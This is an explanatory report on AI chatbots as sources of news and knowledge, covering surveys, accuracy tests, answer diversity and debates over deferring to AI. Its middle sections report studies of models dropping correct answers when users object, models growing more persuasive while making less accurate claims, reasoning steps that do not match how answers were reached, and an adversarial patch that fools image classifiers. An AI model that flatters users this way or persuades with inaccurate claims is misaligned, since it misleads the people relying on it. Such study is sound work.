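A few hours before the vote, the Bureau had published its largest downward revisions since the ones that led to McEntarfer's firing. The law still allows a president to remove a commissioner at any time. The administration also plans to take job protections away from an estimated 50,000 federal employees whose work influences policy. Groshen fears that this group will include statisticians, who produce figures that affect policy but have no part in making policy.

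## AI systems as sources, 2022 to 2026

An AI chatbot writes a separate answer for each person who asks, so a mistake may never reach anyone who would recognise it, whereas everyone can read and criticise the single unemployment rate that a statistical agency publishes. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, run on language models, programs that learn from enormous amounts of text to predict the next word. Popular chatbots can also search the web and use what they find in their answers.

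### How many people use AI, and how many trust it

Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports that 49% of American adults used chatbots in February 2026, up from 33% in 2024, when the question had slightly different wording. In the 2026 survey, 42% used them to search for information, 20% to get medical advice and 13% to get news. Sixty percent read the AI summaries that search engines put above their results. Google's users cannot turn these summaries off, so reading them is weak evidence of trust.

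By August, 15% of American adults were getting news from chatbots at least sometimes, up from 9% a year earlier, according to Pew's *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026). Another 65% never did, and only 1% preferred chatbots to other ways of getting news. The Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report 2026* (2026) covers almost 100,000 people in 48 markets, and its chapter *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) puts weekly use for news at 10%, up from 7% in 2025. Press Gazette points out that the Institute found no rise in the United States or Britain. Pew and the Institute could both be right about the United States, because Pew asked how often people got news from chatbots and the Institute asked about weekly use.

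Only 20% of people in the Reuters Institute's survey trusted news from chatbots, compared with 37% who trusted most news most of the time. Trust in news from chatbots was 44% among people who used chatbots and 17% among those who did not. People who trust chatbots may be more likely to try them, or trying them may build trust, and one survey cannot separate these explanations. Many people use chatbots for news without trusting them. In Haner's figures, 57% of Americans who ever get news from chatbots say they come across inaccurate information at least sometimes.

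Suspicious users could protect themselves by opening the original articles. About 9% of people surveyed in 27 markets used chatbots for news, and nearly half of those users (4% of everyone surveyed) said they always or often clicked through to the source. They were more likely than users of search engines or social media to say they clicked through to verify the news. But people tend to overstate how carefully they check. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which fewer than 1% of people who saw one of Google's AI summaries clicked on a link to check it.

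A third of people who use chatbots for news ask them whether a news source is reliable. They rely on a chatbot to judge sources, a task Goldman gave to laypeople, and they now have to judge whether the chatbot itself is reliable.

### Chatbots against search engines on foreign propaganda

In July 2026 the American public radio network NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news websites, tested whether chatbots would repeat foreign propaganda (*We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, NPR, 2026). NewsGuard picked 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025, and the researchers wrote two questions about each. One was neutral, such as whether an event had happened. The other assumed the false story was true, such as "Why did Ukraine bomb the monastery?" about a monastery that Russia had shelled.

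The researchers put all 30 questions to six chatbots and four search engines. NPR checked whether each chatbot's answer corrected the false story at the start, analysed it accurately somewhere, and reached the right conclusion. It classed an answer that did all three as a debunking, one that did none as a complete failure, and any other as "muddled". A search engine failed if the only relevant links on its first page repeated the false story uncritically. Abu-Fadel (2026) reports the counts in *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*.

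| | Results tested | Failed to challenge the false story |
|---|---|---|
| **Chatbots** | 180 | 12 (7%) |
| **Search engines' links** | 120 | 18 (15%) |
| **AI summaries above the links** | 62 | A higher rate than the links |

The chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time, so roughly another 33 answers were muddled. Meta AI, for example, attributed a false story about Ukrainian soldiers in France to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. It said only in the sixth paragraph that it could not find official confirmation, so a reader who stopped before then would have been misinformed. If muddled answers count as failures, the chatbots failed about a quarter of the time.

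The comparison with search engines is also rougher than it looks in the table. A search page passed even if only one of its ten links was sound, though a user who clicked on the first result might still have read a false story. This lenient standard understates the chatbots' advantage. But one of the four search engines was Yandex, which is Russian, so the average may understate Google's performance. Fifteen stories is also a small sample, since chatbots will often fail on the same ones.

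Still, the result is encouraging, because searching misled people about new and disputed claims in Aslett's experiments. A chatbot can find a correction that the user's own search terms would miss. Mike Caulfield, an expert on digital literacy, told NPR that a chatbot once found him the only existing debunking of a conspiracy theory, which was in Turkish. But someone must have published the correction first. Abu-Fadel cites a study by Morgan Wack and others in which AI models rejected 93% of false stories that at least one certified fact-checker had addressed, and 76% of those that none had. Chatbots therefore depend on fact-checkers, much as Cavallo's supermarket index depended on official weights.

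NPR asked its questions in English, including one about a petition against Taiwan's president. ChatGPT traced the reported number of signatures to Chinese state media. NewsGuard asked the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek a similar question in Mandarin, and DeepSeek cited the Russian outlet Sputnik to claim that more than a third of Taiwan's population had signed. The tests differed in both chatbot and language, so they cannot show which mattered more. NPR also mentions research in *Nature* in which the same models gave more positive answers about China's government in Chinese than in English.

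Google objected that the questions were rare and that many of the "failed" answers contained useful context and links. The company had already updated some of its answers, and the questions NPR reported to Microsoft no longer produce a summary. These fixes help people who ask the same questions, but they do not show how well the systems would handle the next false story.

In *Is AI a moderating our information landscape?*, Kotran (2026) argues that social media is the more important comparison. Social media companies profit from posts that hold people's attention, he says, whereas AI companies' most valuable customers are lawyers, bankers and consultants, who need accurate answers, so people who ask a chatbot instead of scrolling through a feed should end up with better sources. His argument about incentives is plausible and resembles the one about Ochs's subscribers. But the Reuters Institute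 found that the people most likely to use chatbots for news already followed it most closely, and only 1% called AI their main source. So far, most users seem to use chatbots alongside their other news sources rather than in place of them.

### Why other tests find more errors

In October 2025, nine months before NPR's test, the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, published much worse results. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries assessed more than 3,000 answers about the news from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, missing, misleading or wrong sources in 31%, and major inaccuracies in 20% (EBU, 2025). The News International's *AI assistants distort news in nearly half their responses, EBU–BBC study finds* adds that 81% had at least a minor problem.

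The two tests measured different things. An answer could correctly state that Russia had shelled the monastery and still fail the EBU's test because its link led to the wrong article. The 20% figure is more useful to someone who wants to know what happened. The average also combines very different results for different products. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, mainly because of poor sourcing, according to *Nearly half of AI-generated answers contain an error, finds EBU-BBC report*. If each assistant supplied a quarter of the answers, the other three averaged about 35%.

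Broadcasters have an interest in the result, since they compete with AI companies for audiences. In Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), Luis Jiménez, who works on partnerships for the EBU's news service, complains that AI companies place themselves between newsrooms and audiences and hide bylines and editorial principles. His complaint is reasonable, because readers use bylines to judge articles. But the journalists in the 2025 study were not given human-written answers to assess by the same standard, so the study cannot show how much worse the assistants were than a newspaper. The article still relied on the 2025 results in July 2026, although the companies had released several newer models by then.

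Citations in AI answers are still sometimes missing or faulty. NPR cites researchers at Washington University in St Louis who found that the cited pages did not support about one in nine factual claims in Google's AI summaries. Most of these claims may have been true, since only a small fraction were fabricated. If unsupported claims fall at random, about 69% of summaries with ten claims will contain at least one.

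Refusals also complicate the comparison between years. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that ten leading AI tools repeated false claims in 35% of its tests in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier, but the tools also stopped declining to answer over that year.

| | August 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| **Repeated the false claim** | 18% | 35% |
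| **Declined to answer** | 31% | 0% |
| **Remaining answers** | 51% | 65% |

If the remaining answers were correct, the tools gave more correct answers as well as more false ones. Among the questions they answered, the share of false answers rose from 26% to 35%, a much smaller rise than the headline increase. Users are still worse off in one respect, because a false answer, unlike a refusal, does not prompt them to look elsewhere.

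All these tests score one answer to each question. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues at Google, November 2026) also tested whether models were consistently right. Its 544 questions are easy for people and were developed from questions that at least one model had already got wrong. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When a model had to be right every time, across repeated tries and slightly different versions of the question, the average fell to 86%.

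A small error rate is enough to cause this. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it will answer all five versions of a question correctly only about 86% of the time. Kelly and colleagues argue that ordinary tests measure a model's best performance and not its worst. Most people judge a source by its usual performance, and a user who checks one answer and finds it right may assume that the chatbot will give the same answer tomorrow. In *Matter of Weber*, the judge found that Copilot gave different answers to the same question.

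The test is limited evidence about how models handle disputed questions. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and a model that misreads a picture of a clock may answer history questions much more consistently. The test's questions also have undisputed answers, but a model that always gives the same answer to a disputed question may be repeating the same mistake.

### A narrower range of claims

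Even accurate answers can leave people less well informed if everyone gets the same few facts. In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) measured how varied AI systems' answers are. They gave 27 systems 200 differently worded requests on each of 155 topics, such as "write me an essay about" democracy. Software split the 1.7 million answers into 70 million claims and grouped those that meant the same thing.

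Counting the groups would give a claim that appeared once as much importance as one that appeared in every answer. The researchers therefore used a measure that ecologists apply to species, called Hill–Shannon diversity:

*D* = exp(−Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ)

Here *p*ᵢ is the share of all claims that belong to group *i*. If a model makes four different claims equally often, *D* is 4. If one of them makes up 70% of the total and the others 10% each, *D* is about 2.6, because the model mostly repeats one claim.

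The most varied system, GPT-5, scored 2,621 on average. The top 40 Google results for the same topics scored 3,110, about 19% more, and the researchers consider this a low estimate for search. Scores had risen over the previous three years in every family of models except Alibaba's Qwen. Letting models read search results raised the average from about 940 to about 1,600. Larger models produced less variety than smaller ones, perhaps because they memorise more of their training text and so repeat the same phrases and facts.

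The models' claims about a country were closer to English Wikipedia than to the local-language edition for five of the eight countries tested, and closer to the local-language edition for none. Someone who asks in English about an event in another country is therefore more likely to get English speakers' version of it.

More variety is not always better, because the measure counts false claims as well as true ones, and the web contains plenty of both. No one reads forty pages about democracy, so a single user may learn more from one good AI answer than from the first two links. Losing variety does more harm to a society as a whole. If a million people ask the same chatbot, their agreement, like that of the guru's disciples, is hardly stronger evidence than one person's opinion.

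Systems newer than GPT-5 have not solved the problem. *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar, 2026) looked only at valid answers, so models got no credit for mistakes. It found that the leading models often reduced a large number of valid answers to a few standard ones.

### What can make an answer seem more reliable than it is

Many AI systems write out intermediate steps before answering, a technique called chain of thought. It often makes their answers more accurate, and users usually see the steps or a summary of them. Lack and colleagues argue that this display looks like human reasoning and encourages people to treat the system as a superior thinker. Someone who sees a chatbot propose one diagnosis and then switch to another may conclude that it understands medicine. Yet the steps do not always reflect how the model reached its answer. Lack and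 colleagues would discourage people from asking models to explain their answers, and want AI literacy training to warn against it.

They present an argument, not an experiment, and they accept that visible steps do not necessarily make people defer, though they cite research in which an explanation increased trust even though its content was random. Their advice still goes too far. A patient can check whether a stated reason is true, whatever process produced it, and can notice if the chatbot has assumed the wrong age or missed an allergy. Jäger's "Socratic" authority depends on giving people reasons they can assess. The danger is greatest for users who see an explanation but cannot judge it.

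Users may also test a chatbot by objecting and seeing how it responds. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026) examined this with 14 models in 2,310 scripted conversations. After each model answered, a simulated user objected without offering new evidence, with a remark such as "That's completely false". The models were agreeable in 85% of their replies but kept their original claim in 65%. They apologised in a third of the replies, and in 59% of those they did not change their answer.

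Politeness is therefore a poor sign of whether a model has changed its answer. The share of replies in which models dropped their claims ranged from 0.8% for GPT-5.2 to 40% for a small, older DeepSeek model. The models referred the user to a doctor or another outside authority in 57% of replies about health advice, compared with 6% for questions of fact.

A chatbot's refusal to change an answer is evidence that the answer is right only if the chatbot keeps right answers more often than wrong ones. Suppose a chatbot is right 80% of the time. If it keeps 65% of its answers whether they are right or wrong, the user learns nothing by objecting. If it keeps 90% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones, an answer it keeps after an objection is right about 92% of the time, and one it withdraws still has a 36% chance of being right. Alnasser and colleagues cite earlier work by Laban and others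 in which models reversed about 46% of their answers when asked "are you sure?", and their accuracy fell by an average of 17%. A better method, from Caulfield, is to ask the chatbot to look at the evidence and sources again. He says the second answer is usually better.

An answer full of factual claims can also mislead. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had 19 models try to persuade nearly 77,000 people on 707 political issues, then checked the accuracy of more than 466,000 of the models' claims. Training models to persuade made them up to 51% more persuasive, and changing their instructions made them up to 27% more so. Both had more effect than using a larger model or tailoring the argument to the person. They worked largely by getting models to give more information, and where they increased persuasiveness,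 they also made the models' claims less accurate.

This finding does not mean that false claims persuade people better than true ones, since a model that has to produce many claims for one side may run out of good ones. The researchers also told the models to persuade, which ordinary users seldom do. But the finding gives laypeople another reason to share Goldman's doubts about quick, smooth answers, because a chatbot can produce them on any subject, for either side.

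### Proofs that outsiders can check

In mathematics, nobody has to rely on such signs, because a proof is either valid or invalid. Checking one used to take other mathematicians months or years, and readers had to trust their judgement. Proof checkers such as Lean, a programming language for writing mathematics, remove most of the need for that trust.

To prove in Lean that the sum of two even numbers is even, the author first defines a number *n* as even if *n* = *k* + *k* for some whole number *k*. The proof then starts with two even numbers, *a* = *k* + *k* and *b* = *m* + *m*, and rearranges their sum as (*k* + *m*) + (*k* + *m*), which fits the definition. A small program in Lean, called the kernel, checks that every step follows from the definitions, the basic axioms or theorems it has already checked, and rejects the proof if any step does not.

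Anyone can run this check without understanding the proof. A proof passes only if it is valid, whether a famous mathematician or an AI system wrote it. Users have to trust the kernel, but thousands of people use the same one, and programmers have written separate checkers that can test a proof again. This is a purer form of mechanical objectivity than cost-benefit analysis, because no choice like whether to count the boating benefit of a dam can get an invalid step past the kernel.

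People still have to check that the theorem means what they think it means. Lean's natural numbers start at zero, for example, so it treats 2 − 3 as 0 when both are natural numbers. An author who forgets this can prove a theorem about a different subtraction from the one readers have in mind. Lean will correctly accept the proof, but it cannot detect the mismatch. Readers also need to check that the author has not added extra assumptions, which Lean can list.

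Checking the definitions in a formal proof matters more when they are harder than that of an even number. On 26 October 2026 OpenAI released a computer-checked proof, found by AI, that quantum Yang–Mills theory is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. The theory describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. A proof checker can confirm each step, but only people who know the physics can say whether the formal definitions describe the theory that physicists use. In November a committee of five outside experts accepted the proof. Dan Kagan-Kans explains in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* that the proof solves half of a Millennium Prize problem and leaves the other half, the "mass gap", open.

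The committee's report, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang–Mills Theory* by Douglas, Gross and colleagues, also says that OpenAI did not properly credit the earlier human work on which the proof rests. Lean could not detect this, because a theorem's validity does not depend on who deserves the credit. The committee therefore had two jobs that Lean could not do, although outsiders no longer had to rely on the committee to find a faulty step.

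Proof checkers also don't test whether the person who submits a proof understands it. This lack of understanding has become a practical problem for STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science. Its programme committee says in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Under experimental rules for 2027, each author can submit at most five papers. Submissions are public and carry the authors' names, and one author must explain each paper in a video. Authors and reviewers may both use AI.

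The rules have not kept submissions down. The two previous conferences each drew about 800, and the list for 2027 showed 1,665 in November. A video is at least a sensible response, because a well-written paper is no longer good evidence that its author understands the subject. Some theory professors want a similar change in hiring. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow writes in *How Will We Judge?* that they have urged universities to consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards, along with any earlier ones, and to test how well the candidate understands them.

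In a survey by Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, about 70% of 268 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months. Worried people may have been more willing to reply, as opponents of the New Deal were in the Literary Digest's 1936 poll. Even so, few other groups have had such direct reasons to accept that AI is good at their work, since any mathematician can run an AI's proofs through a checker.

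### Judging research proposals

No program can check whether a research proposal is a good idea. In *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton tested whether AI models could judge this by giving them 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals, already labelled by experts, and asking which proposal in each pair was better. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing and an estimated 77% for a human expert.

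With only 92 pairs, 60%, or about 55 matches, is not much better than guessing. Someone tossing a coin would do at least that well about one time in 25. The score also came from the best of several models, which makes luck a more likely explanation. The human figure, about 71 matches, is far too high to be explained by luck.

In November 2026 Sarah Wang repeated the test with newer models. Two scored close to chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored slightly below 50%, which could be luck and does not show that it has worse judgement than its predecessors. The newer models were much better than the earlier ones at mathematics and programming, but there is no sign that they were better at picking the experts' preferred proposal. Someone who trusts a model's opinion of a research plan because the model has proved difficult theorems is making the same mistake as the investors in mortgage securities.

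The test favours the humans because it scores everyone by agreement with experts. People who trained in the same field may share the same tastes, including bad ones, and Mizrahi's evidence gives some reason to doubt experts who judge under uncertainty. A model that disagreed with them could occasionally be right. In mathematics, it could produce a proof that the experts would have to accept, but here it can only offer arguments, which they would judge with the same tastes.

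Researchers could settle some of these disagreements by carrying out both proposals in each pair and comparing the results a few years later. The comparisons would also begin to give both the experts and the models a track record. But funders will mostly pay for the proposals that experts prefer, so the rejected ones, like the loans that lenders refused to make, will produce no results.

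## Whether to defer to AI on contested questions: arguments, rules and trials

When nobody can check an AI system's past answers against what turned out to be true, people have to decide on other grounds how much to trust it. Philosophers disagree about whether an AI system can be an epistemic authority, and those who think it can disagree about how much its answers should count. Companies and governments have written rules for how AI should handle disputed subjects.

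### Whether an AI system can be an authority

The German philosopher Rico Hauswald argues in a 2025 article, *Artificial Epistemic Authorities*, that some AI systems can be authorities. An authority is usually defined as knowing or understanding much more about a field than a novice does. Language models may not meet this definition, because knowing something requires believing it and they may have no beliefs. Yet people treat AI systems much as they treat experts. They often accept answers from a system that has information they lack, even though they cannot follow how it reached them. Someone who gets conflicting answers from two chatbots is in the same position as a patient whose two doctors disagree.

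Mizrahi (2025), in *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs*, sets out the three solutions that Hauswald considers: deny that AI systems are authorities, accept that they have beliefs, or change the definition of an authority. Hauswald changes the definition so that an authority does not need to have beliefs. On his account, a user defers to an AI system by treating its outputs as signs that certain claims are true, and as strong enough to justify believing those claims. The outputs must be reliably connected to the truth.

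Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, objects that this definition is too broad. A tree's rings are a reliable sign of its age, so under this definition they would be an authority on it. A forester is right to rely on the rings whether or not they count as an authority, but the comparison does show that the definition leaves out a company's control over how its chatbot is trained, which has no equivalent in tree rings.

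Bell adds that a new definition does not help anyone choose between two chatbots. He would treat AI systems like human witnesses and ask Goldman's questions about their track records, their biases and whether they agree. This is sensible, although chatbots trained on much of the same text are not independent witnesses.

Another of Mizrahi's objections is that language models are "bullshit machines", a term that draws on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's definition of bullshit as speech produced without concern for the truth. Hauswald replied in SERRC, an online philosophy journal, asking in his title why there shouldn't be reliable bullshit machines. He has a point, since a thermometer is reliable without any concern for the truth. Mizrahi also objects that a language model cannot take responsibility for what it says.

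*Experts or Authorities?* (Ferrario, Facchini and Termine, 2024) takes a position between Hauswald's and Mizrahi's. According to *New Publication*, a summary from the University of Zurich's IBME, the paper holds that AI systems cannot be experts but can have a weak kind of authority in certain contexts.

### Responsibility and trust in science

Responsibility matters especially in science, where researchers depend on work they cannot check. A biologist may not know enough statistics to find a mistake in a colleague's analysis. Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, describes a widely held view that this kind of cooperation requires trust, not just reliance. A colleague who fakes data betrays the people who trusted her, rather than just disappointing them as a broken microscope would. Scientists can trust one another partly because they can hold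 one another responsible, and because peer review and written records expose some of those who cheat.

Ordinary instruments fit this view, because a scientist who does not understand a microscope can trust the engineers who do. But many AI systems reach their results in ways that nobody, including their developers, can fully follow. Koskinen describes a small, colourful patch that researchers designed to fool image-recognition programs. When the researchers placed the patch in a scene, the programs labelled the image a toaster, whatever else was there. A scientist would notice that label on a photograph of seagulls, but might miss a subtler mistake.

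The philosophers Juan Durán and Nico Formanek reply that scientists can justify relying on an opaque program by testing it thoroughly and looking at its past successes. Koskinen agrees that scientists do this, but thinks this justification leaves out responsibility. For example, a program that looks for tumours has to balance missed cancers against false alarms, and it may be that nobody understands the program well enough to answer for that balance. Other philosophers suggest treating the scientist and the program as a single agent, with the scientist answering for both, but she would then have to answer for a process she cannot monitor.

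Koskinen concludes that philosophers have no good account of trust in AI-based science, but she does not tell scientists to stop using AI. Her worry is much smaller when other people can check the result independently. She accepts, for example, that an opaque program can safely suggest a hypothesis if scientists then test it by other means. Similarly, once Lean has checked a proof, it does not matter how an AI system found it. The difficulty remains when the system's judgement is itself the evidence, as when it is used to decide which side is right across forty conflicting studies. Researchers could test fingerprint examiners on prints whose source they knew, but they have no known answer to compare with the system's judgement of the forty studies.

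### Lange's four conditions, applied to fluoride

Lange accepts that some AI systems may be authorities but rejects preemption, the view that their answers should replace a user's own reasons. He has three main worries. People who know that a system outperforms doctors may assume that it has already considered everything they know. AI systems can also shape what people read, so users may never see evidence that a system is wrong. And a doctor who gives up her own reasoning for an unexplained diagnosis may be left with no reasons at all.

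The worry about unexplained answers applies more to a program that reads X-rays than to a chatbot, which can produce long explanations of its answers. But there is some evidence that uncritical deference is harmful. Alnasser and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Klingbeil and others in which people who followed an AI's recommendations without scrutiny made worse decisions than those who engaged with its reasoning.

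Lange proposes that people should defer to an AI authority by default, but hold back or reconsider if any of four conditions applies. The dispute over fluoride in drinking water shows how this might work. Fluoride protects teeth, and many American cities add it to their water at a recommended level of 0.7 milligrams per litre. In August 2024 the US National Toxicology Program concluded with moderate confidence that levels above 1.5 milligrams per litre are associated with lower IQ in children. It did not have enough evidence to say whether 0.7 milligrams affects IQ. Utah and Florida banned fluoridation in 2025, while the American Dental Association continued to support it.

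Suppose a resident asks a chatbot whether her city should stop adding fluoride.

| Hold back if | Does it apply here? |
|---|---|
| The question is outside the domain in which the AI has proved reliable | Yes. Doing well on medical questions with known answers does not show that a chatbot can settle this one |
| There is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors | She can't easily tell, because she sees only the answers to her own questions |
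| A comparably reliable human or AI authority disagrees | Yes, if she considers the experts on both sides comparable |
| She has independent evidence that the AI probably did not consider | Perhaps. She may know that the local plant has twice added too much fluoride by mistake |

The condition about other authorities causes the most trouble. On many contested questions, some apparently comparable authority will disagree with the AI whatever it says, so people who follow Lange's rule will have to hold back from deferring just when they most want help. The resident could avoid this by deciding that one side's experts are less reliable, but laypeople find that very hard to judge.

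Lange's rule is more useful if she splits up her question. A chatbot can tell her what the National Toxicology Program concluded about each level of fluoride, and she has little reason not to trust its answer, since she can check it against the published summary. Whether 0.7 milligrams affects IQ is unresolved, so a confident yes or no should make her trust the chatbot less. Whether fewer cavities are worth a small possible risk is a question of values, and no test could show that a chatbot answers it reliably.

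Lange suggests that people with new evidence tell the AI about it and ask again. This would work well for the treatment plant's mistakes, which the chatbot may have no information about. But people can easily overestimate how new their evidence is. Someone who has just watched a video about fluoride and IQ may think she has evidence that the chatbot lacks.

Lange himself thinks few current systems qualify as authorities. To qualify, a system would need sustained accuracy in its domain, continuing checks on its reliability, and a way for users to notice when one of the four conditions applies. He says some medical imaging systems come close, because they do one narrow job, have been through clinical trials and let doctors question odd results.

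### The reply from defenders of preemption

A defender of preemption could accept three of Lange's conditions, because preemption requires people to defer only to authorities. If a question is outside an AI's domain, if the AI is biased, or if an equally good source disagrees, the user has reason to doubt that the AI is an authority on that question. Only the condition about new evidence allows users to overrule a source they still accept as an authority.

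Overruling a good source is risky. Suppose an AI system answers 90 out of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, and a user accepts its answers on all but ten, where she overrules it because she thinks she has new evidence. If she is no better than chance at spotting its mistakes, it was probably right on nine of the ten, and her score falls from 90 to 82. If she is good at spotting them, and the AI was wrong on six of the ten, her score rises to 92. She gains only if the AI is wrong on more than half of the questions she picks, although it is wrong on just a tenth of all 100 questions.

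Lange also gives reasons why preemption might suit AI better than it suits human experts. AI systems do not get tired, some avoid common human biases, and developers can improve them faster than a person can gain experience. He adds that AI systems work without social or economic pressures, but this claim is doubtful when the company that trains a chatbot also has to sell it.

The defender's arithmetic is convincing when somebody has counted the 90 correct answers. Nobody can count correct answers in disputes that remain unsettled, so the track-record argument doesn't apply to them. Where a track record exists, the two sides are closer than their names suggest. Lange calls his proposal a total evidence view, but a user who finds that none of his conditions applies defers without weighing anything.

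### One AI arbiter or many human intermediaries

Lange and the defenders of preemption discuss what one person should believe. *Who Checks the Fact-Checkers?* considers what would happen if governments and technology companies used AI to decide which claims everybody else could see. Under this "techno-legal" approach, the law would prohibit misinformation, and AI systems would find it, then label it, make it less prominent or delete it.

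The paper's main example is the phrase "killer vaccine". The European Medicines Agency has reported about one death for every 100,000 doses of Covid vaccine. The figure is real, but it counts deaths after vaccination, many of which may have had other causes, so the phrase is very misleading. AI mostly detects misinformation by its typical features, so it can miss a misleading claim that lacks them and remove a sound warning about side effects that has them.

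Designers of such a system also face a circular problem. They need to know that its method is reliable before they can trust it to identify misinformation, but they can't check the method without already knowing which claims are misinformation. They could make the AI follow expert consensus, but experts sometimes support a joint position for practical reasons despite their doubts, and a consensus can change. The philosopher Peter Vickers has listed 30 scientific facts that he expects to last, such as that the Sun is a star, but political arguments are seldom about facts like these.

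*Who Checks the Fact-Checkers?* favours relying on human intermediaries, such as journalists, podcasters and campaign groups, who pass on research to the public and criticise one another. Scientists can believe a vaccine study because they understand its data and methods. Most other people cannot judge those, and may need to hear about the study from someone who understands their concerns. Deleting a false claim does not explain to its believers why it is false, and makes it harder for others to find out why they believed it. AI could still help, as one more intermediary that anyone may criticise.

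The paper admits that untrustworthy intermediaries can win people's confidence in the same ways as good ones, and that there is usually no neutral way to tell them apart. It argues that pretending to have one would be worse. This position relies heavily on mutual criticism, which often fails. Readers of a party newspaper may never hear its critics, and many critics on Croatian Wikipedia left.

The circularity problem is also less serious than the paper suggests. If later evidence settles a dispute, designers can check whether their system was right without relying on its method, much as anyone can check a predicted eclipse. They cannot do this while a dispute is still going on, or for questions that no evidence will settle. The paper's objections are therefore strongest against using AI to censor claims about open questions, and weaker against a chatbot that answers when someone asks. But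 if most people ask the same few chatbots, those chatbots could become something close to a central arbiter without any law being passed.

### Finnveden's proposals

The researcher Lukas Finnveden has suggested how outsiders could tell whether such chatbots deserve their influence. In Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), he proposes that developers publish the rules that determine what their systems say, and that independent evaluators report on how truthful the systems are. The evaluators would measure:

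- what share of an AI's statements are clearly true, debatable or clearly false
- whether it contradicts itself when it talks to different audiences
- whether it becomes more evasive, or changes its tone or sources, when a similar question has political or commercial implications
- whether people answer questions on a subject better or worse after discussing related matters with it.

Testing what people have learned from a chatbot could catch one that misleads them without saying anything false, for example by mentioning only the studies that support one side. Comparing the answers a chatbot gives to different audiences would help the resident in the fluoride example, who cannot see what it tells her neighbours. But this comparison would not catch a chatbot that gives everyone the same wrong answer.

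Finnveden also wants institutions with different political affiliations to verify claims about AI, so that as many people as possible have a verifier they trust. Or each side could train its own truth-seeking AI and see whether the answers converge. The American unions' wartime price survey in Detroit is a good precedent because it supported official figures that the unions were disputing. But verifiers might become as lenient as the bond-rating agencies if developers could choose and pay them.

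Forethought's *Project ideas* (2024), also by Finnveden, suggests that people should agree on which AI methods to trust before anyone knows what answers those methods will give on controversial subjects. Once the answers are known, the losing side will have a reason to deny that the methods are reliable. He suggests that governments could set up a non-partisan agency, modelled on the Congressional Budget Office, to provide AI advice, or a non-partisan body to verify that government AI is neutral and honest. He is more cautious about laws against AI falsehoods, because a government could use them to push its own politics.

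### Who judges whether an AI is neutral

Several developers have put part of this into practice. OpenAI's *Model Spec*, first published in 2024, tells its models to be objective by default. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, rewritten in January 2026, asks them to offer balanced information on contested questions and generally not to volunteer opinions on divisive issues. Where the evidence is clear, it tells them to state it plainly instead of seeking balance.

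President Trump's July 2025 executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* requires the language models that federal agencies buy to be truthful, to acknowledge uncertainty, and to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools". Developers may not intentionally build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

| | What the judges look at | Who judges |
|---|---|---|
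| **OpenAI, October 2025** | Answers to about 500 questions on 100 topics, with wording from strongly liberal to strongly conservative | An OpenAI model |
| **Anthropic, November 2025** | Answers to 1,350 pairs of requests from opposite political sides | A Claude model, with checks against other models and people |
| **US executive order, July 2025** | Documents from the developer and complaints from users | The agency that buys the model |

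OpenAI's test looks for five faults, such as presenting a political opinion as the model's own, covering only one side, or dismissing the user's view. The company reported that its GPT-5 models scored about 30% better than their predecessors. It also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT answers showed signs of political bias. The rate among political answers could be higher, because most conversations with ChatGPT have nothing to do with politics. If 1% of answers were political, for example, up to 1% of those could be biased.

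Anthropic tests models for political even-handedness by asking each one to help both sides in the same way, such as by writing one essay for the Democrats' health policy and one for the Republicans', and comparing the quality of the two answers. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, xAI's Grok 4 96%, two Claude models 95% and 94%, GPT-5 89% and Meta's Llama 4 66%. Anthropic published the test so that others could repeat it, and admitted that there is no agreed definition of political bias.

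Claude was grading its own answers, so it may have favoured them. When GPT-5 graded the same answers, it agreed with Claude 92% of the time, while human graders agreed with one another 85% of the time. This makes simple favouritism less likely, but the two models may agree because they learned from similar text. The human graders' disagreements may also be informative, since liberals and conservatives can honestly differ about which essay is better.

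Even a perfect score would not show that a model's claims are true. A model that wrote equally good essays for and against the claim that vaccines cause autism would be even-handed, but it could leave readers thinking the evidence is evenly balanced. The test suits disputes about values, where fair treatment of both sides is most of what people can ask for, but disputes about facts also need a test of accuracy.

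The executive order has a different weakness. The White House wrote the definition of neutrality and directs many of the agencies that apply it, so those agencies are not independent of one side in the disputes they judge. The order names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of ideological dogma but gives no example from the right. An official could therefore object to a model's answer because it contradicts the administration, and claim to be defending neutrality. In its favour, the order lets developers comply by disclosing their instructions and test results, and does not normally require them to change a model's views. The Office of Management and Budget's December 2025 guidance also emphasises documents and a way for users to report problems.

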